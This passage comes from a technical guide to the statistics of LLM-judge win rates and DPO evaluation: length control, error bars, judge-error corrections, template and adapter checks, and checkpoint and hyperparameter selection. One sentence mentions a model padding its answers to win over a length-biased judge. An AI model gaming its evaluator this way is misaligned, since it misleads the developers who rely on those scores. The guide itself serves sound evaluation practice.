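With length control, the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models and the human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This increase is encouraging but falls short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.07). The models also differ widely in quality, so the result doesn't show that length control helps compare neighbouring checkpoints. Length control remains in use, and *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports scores from Arena-Hard-v2, which has a similar length term built in.

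Length correction can give undeserved credit to truncated answers. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left only the strongest whole. The raw win rate was 3.7 per cent, but the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a corrected win rate of 25.9 per cent. Limiting the weight on length reduced this to 12.2 per cent. Developers should therefore rule out truncation before relying on a length-controlled win rate.

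### A model that wins 58 per cent overall

A simpler check is to group the comparisons by length. Here is an invented result for 500 prompts, with "similar" meaning within 10 per cent.

| Length of the model's answer | Prompts | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer than the baseline's | 260 | 182 | 70% |
| Similar | 200 | 94 | 47% |
| Shorter | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| All | 500 | 290 | 58% |

The model's overall lead comes entirely from prompts on which it wrote the longer answer. When the answers are similar in length, it shows no advantage, and with a margin of error of about 7 points, it could be slightly better or clearly worse than the baseline. If an earlier checkpoint had won 54 per cent overall and 53 per cent at similar length, the overall win rate would show an improvement, but the win rate at similar length would suggest a decline.

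A model that pads its answers for a judge that favors longer ones would produce this pattern, but so could a model that writes more only when the prompt requires it. The groups also contain different prompts, and those on which both models wrote about the same amount may be mostly simple questions, where neither model has much room to outperform the other.

### When a better answer needs more words

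Length control is based on the assumption that extra length doesn't make an answer better. If a prompt asks for installation instructions and the baseline leaves out two steps, the better answer has to be longer, so setting the length term to zero removes part of a real improvement.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) shows how far a GPT-4 judge's win rates can differ from human win rates on AlpacaEval questions, using three styles of GPT-4 answer.

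| Style of answer | People | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Enhanced for quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw win rates are within about 5 points of the human ones. Length control lowers the score of the quality-enhanced answers to about the baseline's level, although people preferred those answers two-thirds of the time.

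Human preferences can also depend heavily on length. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators preferred the output designed to be better 70.3 per cent of the time. After the researchers regenerated the outputs so that the better one was shorter, that share fell to 43.7 per cent. The annotators may have been rewarding length, or the shorter versions may have lost useful analysis, and the experiment can't separate the two.

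In the 58 per cent example, reading some of the 260 longer answers next to the baseline's is the quickest way to tell whether the extra length is useful. If they mostly add facts or steps the baseline missed, the similar-length figure understates the model's quality, but if they restate the question and repeat their conclusions, the 58 per cent overstates it.

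## Checking whether a fall in win rate is real

Suppose a tuned checkpoint wins 46 per cent of its comparisons with the SFT model on 200 prompts. Training may have made the model worse, but chance, a fault in the test or errors by the judge could also produce this result. Checking for them usually takes fewer resources than another training run. The first check needs only the verdicts the developer has already saved.

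### How far chance can move a win rate

A different set of 200 prompts would have given a slightly different win rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts in a test as a random sample from a much larger population. The standard error then measures how much the result typically varies from one sample to another:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ),

where p is the win rate and n is the number of prompts. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p. For 46 per cent on 200 prompts, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points and the interval runs from about 39 to 53 per cent. The checkpoint could be as good as the SFT model or a good deal worse.

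The same reasoning gives the number of prompts a test needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / (difference to detect)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance, called its power, of detecting a real difference of that size. Distinguishing a 46 per cent win rate from 50 per cent takes about 1,200 prompts. With 200 prompts, a developer can reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more.

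These formulas assume that the average of many scores follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this assumption usually makes error bars too small when there are fewer than a few hundred items. The problem is slight for a 46 per cent win rate over 200 items, but serious for small categories and for rates near 0 or 100 per cent. For the Portuguese model's 0 refusals out of 16, the formula would give a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. The Wilson interval, which Menezes and colleagues use for their final model, gives 0 to 19 per cent.

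Testing many checkpoints also produces false alarms. If ten checkpoints are exactly as good as the SFT model, the chance that at least one looks significantly different is about 40 per cent, assuming the tests are independent. Standard corrections require stronger evidence from each comparison.

### Comparing two checkpoints prompt by prompt

After comparing two checkpoints with the same baseline, a developer often wants to know whether the later one is worse. Here is an invented example with 1,000 prompts and no ties.

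| | Later checkpoint wins | Later checkpoint loses |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint wins | 400 | 100 |
| Earlier checkpoint loses | 60 | 440 |

The win rate has dropped from 50 to 46 per cent. If the developer treats the two rates as separate measurements, the difference has a margin of error of 4.4 points, so it could be due to chance. But the two checkpoints had the same result on 840 of the 1,000 prompts. On the other 160, the later checkpoint lost 100 that the earlier one had won and won 60 that the earlier one had lost. Taking the difference on each prompt (−1, 0 or 1) and computing the standard error of those differences reduces the margin to 2.5 points. The fall is then between 1.5 and 6.5 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

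Miller recommends this paired analysis whenever two models have answered the same questions. It needs no extra data and helps most when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, as neighbouring checkpoints usually do. McNemar's test uses the same two counts, 100 and 60. Menezes and colleagues used it to compare their final model with a rival. Each model had wrongly refused 17 of 184 harmless requests, but they had refused entirely different ones, which the identical totals did not show.

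Ties make a win rate less variable, because a tie counts as half a point, which is never far from the average. If a share t of the prompts end in ties, p(1 − p) in the standard error becomes p(1 − p) − t/4. With 62 wins, 60 ties and 78 losses, the win rate is still 46 per cent, but the margin drops from 6.9 to 5.8 points. Leaving out the ties would change the win rate to 44 per cent.

Related prompts, by contrast, widen the margin of error. Suppose the 200 prompts are five questions about each of 40 documents. If a model always wins all five questions about a document or loses all five, the test contains only 40 independent results, and the margin grows to 15 points. Real groups are rarely that uniform. Miller measured the effect on reading and mathematics tests by adding up how much the scores within each group vary together. On one reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the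 correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. On another, it was only 10 per cent larger. Groups of this kind also include follow-up questions in a conversation, translations of one prompt and prompts built from one template.

If new prompts are hard to find, the model can write several answers to each existing one. This averages out the randomness in individual answers but not the randomness in which prompts are in the test. In one of Miller's examples, with right-or-wrong questions spread evenly over all levels of difficulty, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half. Adding more answers can never reduce it by more than two thirds. The developer has to average the scores for each prompt before computing the standard error, because answers to the same prompt are not independent.

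In the same example, lowering the temperature to 0 leaves the total variance with one answer per question exactly the same, because each question becomes a certain win or a certain loss. Repeated sampling can then no longer reduce that variance. The lower temperature can also change the average score, so the developer would be measuring a model that users never see.

### Testing the test

A large sample makes a faulty measurement more precise but does not correct it. The quickest check for faults is to count the items and confirm that every prompt has an answer from each model and a verdict. The developer should also look for empty answers, cut-off answers and refusals by the judge. In the Portuguese project, a limit of 512 tokens cut off up to 32 per cent of a model's answers, so Menezes and colleagues regenerated them all with a limit of 1,024.

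Next, the developer can compare the SFT model with itself. The model writes one set of answers through the software that runs the tuned model, and another through the software that produced the baseline's answers. Because the same model wrote both sets, each should win about half the time, and on 1,000 prompts the result should usually fall between 47 and 53 per cent. If the set from the tuned model's software won only 43 per cent, that would mean the test puts the tuned model's side at a disadvantage regardless of training. For example, the two sides might have different token limits, or the software might always show the judge the same side first.

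This test can't detect a fault that affects both sides equally, such as the same wrong prompt format. It also can't show whether the software has loaded the tuned weights.

### Checking which model is running

Many developers tune an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. If the evaluation software doesn't load the adapter, it tests the SFT model under the tuned model's name, and the win rate against the SFT model comes out near 50 per cent. If it loads an adapter from another checkpoint, the win rate could be almost anything.

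To check that the evaluation software runs the trained model correctly, the developer can use it to compute the log-probabilities of the answers in a few stored pairs, then compare them with the training software's values at the same checkpoint. In the one-pair example, the policy's values were −130 and −128. If the evaluation copy gives the reference model's −120 and −115 instead, the adapter is missing. If its values match neither model, the weights, the prompt format or the way the software splits text into tokens probably differs from training. Small discrepancies are normal because different software rounds differently.

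Rounding can weaken an adapter. Before releasing a model, developers often merge the adapter into the main weights, which they may store with only two or three significant digits. A change of less than about 0.2 per cent of a weight can then disappear. Menezes and colleagues found that their DPO run left the model's answers unchanged, but they ruled out this kind of rounding as the reason because they had loaded the adapter without merging it.

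### Prompt format and decoding settings

A chat model receives a user's words inside a template of fixed text and markers, such as one that opens the user's turn. A system prompt may add general instructions. The model has learned to answer text in that format, so evaluating it with a different one can make it look much worse than it is.

Menezes and colleagues tested how the chat template affects a checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning, before any safety training. They asked four questions in three versions of the template the model had trained on, and again in three common chat templates it had not trained on. The average probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote was 0.656 with the trained template and 0.347 with the others. This measures confidence rather than correctness, but the answers with the other templates were also badly wrong. For example, the model described a photograph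 when asked about photosynthesis and listed computer parts when asked for Brazil's states.

Four questions and one checkpoint are too few to estimate the effect precisely. They do show that when a model's answers are completely off topic, the wrong template may be the cause. The model still lacked knowledge when given the template it was trained on. In an earlier test, five wordings in that format produced five different wrong answers.

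A mismatch can also begin in training. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) reports tuning a 9-billion-parameter model to act as a customer-service agent on a benchmark of 375 tasks. In use, the agent's system prompt included a plan for choosing tools, but the first set of preference pairs left it out. Adding the adapter trained on those pairs reduced the average reward from 0.349 to 0.296. Tang then rebuilt the pairs with the full prompt, and a new adapter raised the reward from 0.338 to 0.355.

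The prompt is a plausible cause of the drop, but the second version also had a revised planning system, so the comparison doesn't isolate the prompt's effect. The drop could also be due to chance. If each task had been scored 0 or 1 in a single run, and the two averages were treated as independent, the difference between them would have a margin of error of about 7 points, more than the 5.3-point drop. Comparing the two versions task by task might narrow that margin, but the study includes no error bars.

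The surest way to check the prompt is to print the exact tokens the evaluation software sends to the model and compare them with a training example. Reading the template's settings isn't enough, because the software may use a default instead. The Portuguese model came with no chat template configured, so the usual automatic formatting would have used the wrong template.

A model ends its answer with a stop token, and the evaluation software must recognise the one used in training. Otherwise the model may give a good answer and then carry on, repeating itself or inventing the user's next question. If the stored answers had no stop token, preference tuning never directly trained the model to stop. The temperature, token limit and any repetition penalty should be the same for every checkpoint and match the settings users will get.

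### When the judge is wrong

If neither chance nor a fault explains the 46 per cent, the judge's mistakes might. Measuring them requires people to compare some of the same answers. Among the pairs where people prefer the tuned model's answer, the judge's sensitivity is the share on which it agrees with them. Its specificity is the share on which it agrees among the pairs where people prefer the baseline's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses these two rates in a formula from 1978, originally for medical screening tests:

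corrected win rate = (observed win rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a judge picks the better response 80 per cent of the time, whichever model wrote it, an observed win rate of 46 per cent implies a true rate of (0.46 − 0.20) / 0.60, or about 43 per cent. A judge that errs equally often in both directions pulls every win rate towards 50 per cent, so the true deficit is larger than the observed one. Such a judge can't make an improvement look like a fall, but one that errs more often against the tuned model can.

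| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected win rate for an observed 46% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 43% |
| 75% | 85% | 52% |
| 70% | 90% | 60% |
| 90% | 70% | 27% |

All four judges are right 80 per cent of the time when people split evenly between the two models. A developer who knows only a judge's overall accuracy therefore can't tell whether the true win rate is above or below 50 per cent.

The correction treats human verdicts as the truth, although people often disagree about which answer is better. It also assumes that the judge does better than chance, and that its sensitivity and specificity are the same on the labelled pairs as on the test. These rates will differ if the judge reacts to length or style and the two sets differ in these. The win rate on the labelled pairs can differ from that on the test without biasing the result. Ties need a version of the correction with three outcomes,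 which takes more labels because there are more error rates to estimate.

### How many human labels it takes

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that such corrections usually have two steps, first estimating the judge's error rates and then adjusting the result. Errors in the first step carry over to the second. The variance of the corrected win rate θ is therefore

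[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

where p is the observed win rate, q₁ is the sensitivity and q₀ is the specificity. People preferred the tuned model's answer in m₁ of the labelled pairs and the baseline's in m₀. The first term comes from the limited number of prompts and the other two from the limited number of labels.

With 200 labels divided equally and both rates at 80 per cent, the observed 46 per cent on 200 prompts becomes 43 per cent after correction, with a margin of about 15 points. Unlimited prompts would reduce the margin only to 9 points, and reducing it further to 5 would take about 700 labels. A win rate near 50 per cent needs many more labels than the example in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, where about 200 are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. The corrected rate in that example is 0, and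 the interval can't extend below it.

With 700 labels, a developer could report how often people preferred the tuned model from the human labels alone, with a margin of error under 4 percentage points. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85 per cent before the corrected judge can give a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels. None of the judges the paper tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

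Evaluators can also combine the two sources. Prediction-powered inference starts from the judge's win rate and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled prompts. A refined version, PPI++, gives a less accurate judge less weight. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the sensitivity and specificity correction when people label a random subset of the test prompts. Their formulas give these margins for a judge with 80 per cent sensitivity and specificity, a true win rate of 43 per cent, 200 labelled prompts and 1,000 more that only the judge has assessed.

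| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 10.6 points |
| Human labels alone | 6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 6.9 points |
| PPI++ | 5.8 points |

In this case, the judge's 1,000 extra verdicts are worth about 84 more human labels. The older correction is still useful if the labels come from another set of prompts with a different win rate, because that difference would bias both versions of prediction-powered inference.

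### Using the same correction for two models

Reusing one set of labels for every checkpoint can make a comparison worse, though it would save money. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but a judge, Mistral Large, rated its accuracy 12.7 points lower than Qwen's. Correcting both estimates with the same error rates widened Qwen's apparent lead to 33 points. The 95 per cent interval ran from 19 to 49 points, so the wrong conclusion appeared well supported.

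The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by J, so a low value greatly enlarges any mismatch. With separate error rates for each model, the correction no longer gave a confident wrong answer, but its interval was more than 100 points wide. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

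This was an unusually poor judge, and it graded single answers instead of comparing pairs. Fiedler notes that raw win rates have the same kind of bias. Preference tuning often changes an answer's length and style, so a judge may well make different mistakes on two checkpoints. A developer who corrects their win rates should label answers from both checkpoints and report J for each. If the values clearly differ, using one correction for both isn't safe, and if J is low for either, no correction will help much.

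### Reading the losses

It also helps to read the answers, especially those from prompts where the earlier checkpoint won and the later one lost, such as the 100 in the paired example. A reader might go through the answers to 50 of these prompts, along with some where the result was reversed. The reader shouldn't know which model wrote which answer, and should choose the better one before seeing the judge's verdict or explanation.

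After choosing, the reader records what is wrong with the losing answer. Sorting the losses by type shows where to look next.

| What the reader finds | What to check |
|---|---|
| The answer stops in mid-sentence | Token limit |
| A good answer continues into repetition or an invented question | Stop token, then training |
| The answer is about something else or full of stray formatting | Template and loaded weights |
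| The reader prefers the answer that lost | Judge and its instructions |
| The answer is longer but adds nothing | Effect of training on length |
| The answer has a factual error, ignores an instruction or refuses needlessly | Training and its data |

These counts have sampling error too. If 15 of the 50 losses have the same type of fault, the true share could be anywhere from 19 to 44 per cent. Every model also loses some comparisons through ordinary mistakes, so only a type of loss that has become more common can explain the fall. Sorting a similar sample of the earlier checkpoint's losses can help identify those types.

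Reading even a few answers can change a result. Menezes and colleagues used a simple automatic rule to detect refusals, and it marked 6 of their final model's 218 answers to harmful requests as failures. When they read the six, they found that four were refusals in wording the rule didn't cover, and only one was a real safety failure.

Finally, a second judge from a different model family can compare the saved answers again. The developer should repeat the paired analysis with its verdicts, because two judges can give different win rates and still both show a lower win rate for the later checkpoint. If both show a similar fall on the same prompts, a bias specific to one judge is a less likely explanation, though the two may share a bias. If only the first judge shows a fall, people should compare the answers to the prompts on which the judges disagree.

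## Telling a bad checkpoint from a bad method

Suppose the fall in win rate is real, and neither chance, a fault in the test nor the judge explains it. Training has made the model's answers worse, and the developer has to decide what to change. "DPO made the model worse" could mean any of four claims:

- **This checkpoint is bad.** Another checkpoint from the same run gives better answers.
- **This configuration is bad.** The same method would do better on the same data with a different learning rate, beta or number of steps.
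- **These data are bad for this model.** The same method would do better with other preference pairs, even after careful tuning on both datasets.
- **This method is worse.** Another method gives better answers from the same data and SFT model when the developer tunes both equally well.

A single run with several saved checkpoints can show that one of them is bad. Showing that a configuration is bad takes several runs. Showing that the data is at fault takes several runs on each of two datasets, and showing that the method is at fault takes several runs of each method being compared, preferably on more than one dataset.

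### Two methods with four checkpoints each

In this invented example, a developer trains two copies of an SFT model on the same preference pairs, one with method A and the other with method B. The developer saves a checkpoint of each copy at every quarter of the epoch, and a judge compares each checkpoint's answers with the original SFT model's on the same 1,000 prompts.

| Share of the epoch completed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
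|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate of method A | 56% | 55% | 50% | 44% |
| Win rate of method B | 53% | 54% | 54% | 53% |

Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A's last checkpoint is bad, because its win rate is 6 points (nearly four standard errors) below the 50 per cent that the SFT model would score against itself. It is also 12 points below A's first checkpoint. Many preference-tuning runs show this early peak and later decline.

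A's best checkpoint scored 56 per cent and B's scored 54. If the errors are independent, that difference has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so either method could be ahead. A developer who had saved only the final checkpoints would see B ahead by 9 points and might abandon A, although the data do not show that A is the worse method.

They do not prove that A's configuration is bad either, though that is a reasonable guess, since too high a learning rate or too low a beta could produce this decline. B's steady scores would be useful in practice because a developer could stop training at almost any point. But with only one run of each, the steadiness might come from B's settings rather than the method.

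### The order of the tests

The tests that need the least training come first. Testing other checkpoints from the original run needs no new training, trying a new seed needs one more run, and sweeping settings needs many.

| Test | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Judge several checkpoints of one run against the same SFT model | An early checkpoint wins and the last one loses | Bad checkpoint |
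| | Every checkpoint loses | Configuration, data or method |
| Repeat the run with new seeds | The fall appears with only some seeds | Chance in training |
| Sweep beta and the learning rate, with an equal budget for each method | Some settings prevent the fall | Bad configuration |
| Compare methods at similar KL divergence | The gap between them closes | One run moved too far from the reference model |
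| | The gap remains | Method, at least on these data |
| Keep the method and relabel the stored pairs | The win rate rises | Bad labels |
| Keep the method and train on on-policy pairs | The win rate rises | Stored answers too unlike the model's own |
| Keep the data and change the method | One method leads across seeds after equal tuning | Worse method for this model and these data |
| | Every method does badly | Data or SFT model |

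### Choosing a checkpoint without inflating its score

The loss on held-out preference pairs is a poor guide for picking a checkpoint because a lower DPO loss doesn't necessarily mean a higher win rate. In the DPO runs of *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), higher evaluation losses went with better win rates, and stopping at the lowest loss missed the best checkpoint. Developers can log win rates during the run or judge saved checkpoints afterwards, so the paper goes too far in ruling out early stopping on the grounds that nobody can monitor the win rate during training.

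The main obstacle to testing every checkpoint is the computation it takes. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains models to act as agents, and scoring a checkpoint requires running the agent on four benchmarks. In three of its fine-tuning runs, the evaluation loss was lowest near step 600. Four checkpoints were tested in each run, and the one at step 600 was the most accurate in only one run. In the other two, accuracy was highest at the last step, 1,396, so choosing the checkpoint by lowest loss would have meant choosing one that was too early.

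Judging checkpoints creates a problem of its own. The highest of several scores is usually too high, because it tends to belong to a checkpoint that was lucky as well as good. If all the checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score exceeds the true win rate by these amounts on average:

| Checkpoints compared | Excess in standard errors | Excess with 1,000 prompts | Excess with 200 prompts |
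|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.9 points | 2.0 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.6 points | 3.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.4 points | 5.4 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.8 points | 6.2 points |

The excess is smaller when the checkpoints win and lose on mostly the same prompts, as checkpoints from one run usually do. It would be a little over half as large for two checkpoints with the same result on 840 of 1,000 prompts, as in the earlier paired example. It is also smaller when one checkpoint is clearly better than the rest.

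To avoid this bias, the developer should use separate prompts for selection and for the final test. In the example, the developer would use the first 1,000 prompts to select A's checkpoint at 25 per cent and one of B's at 50 or 75 per cent. The judge would then compare only those two with the SFT model on 1,000 new prompts. Choosing a seed, a beta or a learning rate by its score is also selection, so it must not involve the final prompts. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces concerns about early stopping and selection bias back to work from 1998.

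### Repeating the run with new seeds

A seed controls random choices in training, such as the order of the preference pairs. Two runs with identical settings but different seeds produce different models, and an error bar computed from the evaluation prompts doesn't cover that difference. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO, states that its confidence intervals cover only uncertainty about the prompts for the particular checkpoints trained, and leaves wider replication across seeds to future work. More prompts would narrow those intervals but wouldn't show whether a second training run would give the same result.

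In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with DPO on pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, using five seeds. Accuracy on test problems averaged 49.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.27 points. With that much variation, two runs that differed only in their seed would score 3 or more points apart about a third of the time.

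Li also found that many supposed repeats were not independent, because the component that shuffled the training data ignored the chosen seed and always used 0. As a result, DPO scored exactly 51.18 per cent with three different seeds. Identical scores like these can be a sign of a software fault. After fixing it, Li ran DPO three more times and got a standard deviation of only 0.61 points. That is hard to reconcile with the figure of 2.27, so the true variation is uncertain.

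### Sweeping beta and the learning rate

A single configuration may poorly represent what a method can do. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, trying 10 to 18 combinations of beta and learning rate on each. They scored the models on four judged chat benchmarks and seven fixed tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following.

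One of the chat benchmarks uses Elo ratings, in which a lead of d points corresponds to a win probability of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Sixteen configurations of the 4-billion-parameter model used the same method, data and SFT model, but the best led the worst by about 295 points, a win probability of 84.5 per cent. DPO's gain over the SFT model was 176 points, a win probability of 73.3 per cent, but the worst configurations scored below the SFT model. A developer who had tried only one of the worst configurations could have wrongly concluded that DPO harms this model.

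Mahadik and colleagues used one seed per configuration, so some of the 295-point gap is due to chance. Comparing the highest and lowest of 16 runs also makes the gap look larger.

The training metrics did not reliably identify the best settings. On a scale from 0 for the best configuration to 1 for the worst, the configuration with the lowest validation loss averaged 0.62 on the chat benchmarks. For the smallest model, it was the worst configuration. Because the loss depends on beta, Mahadik and colleagues also ranked learning rates separately for each beta and compared those rankings with performance across all 11 benchmarks.

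| Model size (parameters) | Correlation for lower validation loss | Correlation for higher reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | −0.67 | 0.95 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4 billion | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 8 billion | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| 14 billion | 0.67 | 0.11 |

Reward accuracy ranked the learning rates almost perfectly for the two smallest models and was nearly useless for the others. Each correlation is based on only a few learning rates per beta, so the lack of any consistent pattern matters more than the exact values. The results extend the 2024 findings on small models to newer and larger ones.

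A fair comparison gives each method the same tuning budget, meaning the same number of configurations, seeds and judged checkpoints, or the same amount of computing time. Suppose 16 configurations are equally good and seeds cause a standard deviation of 2.27 points, as in Li's larger experiment. The best of the 16 runs would beat a single run by about 4 points on average. Tuning a new method but running DPO once with default settings gives the new method that advantage.

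Methods with equal budgets can use different settings, because the same beta can have different effects in DPO, IPO and SimPO. The range of values tried has to suit each method, and the developer should widen it if the best value lies at its edge. At every model size in Mahadik and colleagues' main experiment, the configuration with the best average over all 11 benchmarks used a beta of 0.01, the lowest value they tried and a tenth of the TRL library's default.

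The best settings also depend on which test the developer cares about. The 8-billion-parameter model did best on the chat benchmarks with a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, and on the fixed tests with a rate ten times higher.

Tuning on a small model to save money can favour configurations that do poorly on a larger one. Mahadik and colleagues ranked nine configurations on every model by their chat scores. The rankings agreed between the two smallest models and among the three largest, but every correlation between the two groups was negative. Short runs of the target model were more useful. After about 30 per cent of training, the ranking on all benchmarks correlated with the final ranking at between 0.63 and 0.90. A developer can use such runs to discard poor configurations, but should be careful about using them to compare methods, since A was ahead of B after a quarter of the epoch in the invented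 example.

### Comparing methods at similar KL divergence

Two methods with the same beta can end up at different distances from the reference model. In the Reddit summary experiments, IPO stayed closer to it than DPO did. The developer can plot win rate against KL divergence for every checkpoint in the sweep to see whether distance explains a gap in win rate.

Suppose A's four checkpoints in the invented example have KL divergences of 6, 14, 30 and 60 nats, and B's have 5, 8, 11 and 14. At 14 nats, A wins 55 per cent of its comparisons and B wins 53, which is no clear difference. A's bad result comes at 60 nats, which B never reached, and B might have declined there too. The next step would be to train A with a lower learning rate or a higher beta. If A had won only 45 per cent at 14 nats, KL divergence would not explain the gap, and the method would be a more likely cause.

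Longer answers tend to raise the KL divergence, so the developer should also report the divergence per token, along with the average answer length. It should also compare the best win rate each method can reach at any distance from the reference model. A method that can move further from that model and keep improving has a real advantage, which a comparison restricted to low KL divergence would hide.

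### Chosen reward and margin as warning signs

Judging every checkpoint in a sweep is expensive, so a logged metric that identified the bad ones would be useful. Tang looked for one while tuning the 9-billion-parameter customer-service agent with 16 DPO configurations that varied beta, the learning rate and the number of steps. Tang measured the outcome by task reward, which depends on checks such as whether the agent left the customer database in the right state, and didn't use a judge to compare answers.

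| Configuration | Beta | Learning rate | Steps | Chosen reward | Margin | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% |
| Overfitted | 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% |
| Catastrophic forgetting | 0.15 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% |

The deployed configuration had the highest task reward of the 16. The overfitted one solved about one of the 97 banking tasks (a reward of 0.01), down from about six (0.062) before any of Tang's changes. The third got much worse at airline and retail tasks, yet it had the widest margin and the highest reward accuracy of the three. Tang concludes that a positive chosen reward, which means the preferred actions have become more probable on average, was a better sign of a good checkpoint than margin or accuracy.

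The overfitted configuration differs from the deployed one only by 50 extra training steps, so it is close to a bad checkpoint of a good run. The third configuration has a different beta, a higher learning rate and more steps, so its failure can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

The chosen actions came from the agent's own successful attempts. For answers typical of the reference model, the average chosen reward falls as the policy moves away from that model, whether the policy gets better or worse, so in Tang's runs this average may have roughly measured distance from the reference model. But the chosen reward is not a general test of quality. In the Portuguese refusal experiment, it was 0.85 even though the model's behaviour did not change, and in other runs the chosen answers became less probable as the win rate rose.

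Tang's evidence is also weak. The 16 configurations cover a third of the 48 possible combinations, and the results have no error bars. Tang used the same 375 tasks to produce the training pairs, choose the best configuration and report its score. DPO's reported gain was 0.017. If chance gave each score a standard error of 0.01, the highest score among 16 equally good configurations would be about 0.018 too high. The real excess may be smaller, because at least two of the 16 were clearly bad and unlikely to score highest.

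Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, used the margin to choose checkpoints. This seems to contradict Tang, but they measured the margin on newly generated pairs. In each training round, the current model wrote 128 answers, and another model's probabilities determined which answer in each of 64 pairs was better. The margin widened at first. Later the model began repeating the same few high-reward sentences, a failure called mode collapse. The two answers in a pair became nearly identical, so the margin and the accuracy fell sharply. Cha and Cho kept the checkpoint where the margin was widest.

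A margin on stored pairs can keep growing regardless of what the model currently writes, whereas a margin on new pairs depends partly on the model's current answers. The peak that Cha and Cho used mainly shows when those answers lost their variety. It does not show that the chosen checkpoint wrote the best answers, and they did not compare that checkpoint with others in a judged test. Their models had only 135 and 360 million parameters, and every text the models generated began with the prompt "The".

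### Keeping the method and changing the data

A developer can test whether the data are at fault by keeping the method and the SFT model but changing the preference pairs. One test is to relabel the stored answers, which shows whether the labels were the problem. Another is to have the SFT model write new answers and the original labeller compare them, which shows whether the stored answers were the problem. The number of pairs should stay the same in both tests. Changing the answers and the labeller together may improve the model, but it won't show which of them was at fault.

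In the largest relevant comparison, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the 13-billion-parameter model Tülu 2 with DPO on 14 preference datasets and averaged its scores over six categories of skill. The SFT model scored 56.8. After DPO, the average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 depending on the dataset, so the choice of data decided whether DPO helped or harmed. The datasets ranged from about 7,000 to 500,000 pairs, so the differences in score don't reflect data quality alone.

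UltraFeedback appeared twice among the 14. The model scored 60.3 when a single overall rating decided which answer was preferred, and 61.0 when the average of separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness decided it. In further tests on parts of UltraFeedback, Ivison and colleagues found that the quality of the preferences mattered more than the quality of the models that wrote the answers.

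The dataset with the lowest average, a 2024 collection of votes from Chatbot Arena, raised the instruction-following score from 44.2 to 50.7 but lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The safety score fell by more than the average did. An evaluation of instruction following alone might have shown an improvement.

Beta and the learning rate may need retuning on a new dataset even when the method stays the same. When Mahadik and colleagues switched to UltraFeedback, the best configuration from the original dataset was still the best for the smallest model, but it was the worst of the nine they tested for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. A developer who reused the old settings for those larger models would have blamed the new data for poor results caused by the configuration. The UltraFeedback runs had about 469 updates, compared with 2,031 on the original dataset, which may partly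 explain why they needed a higher learning rate.

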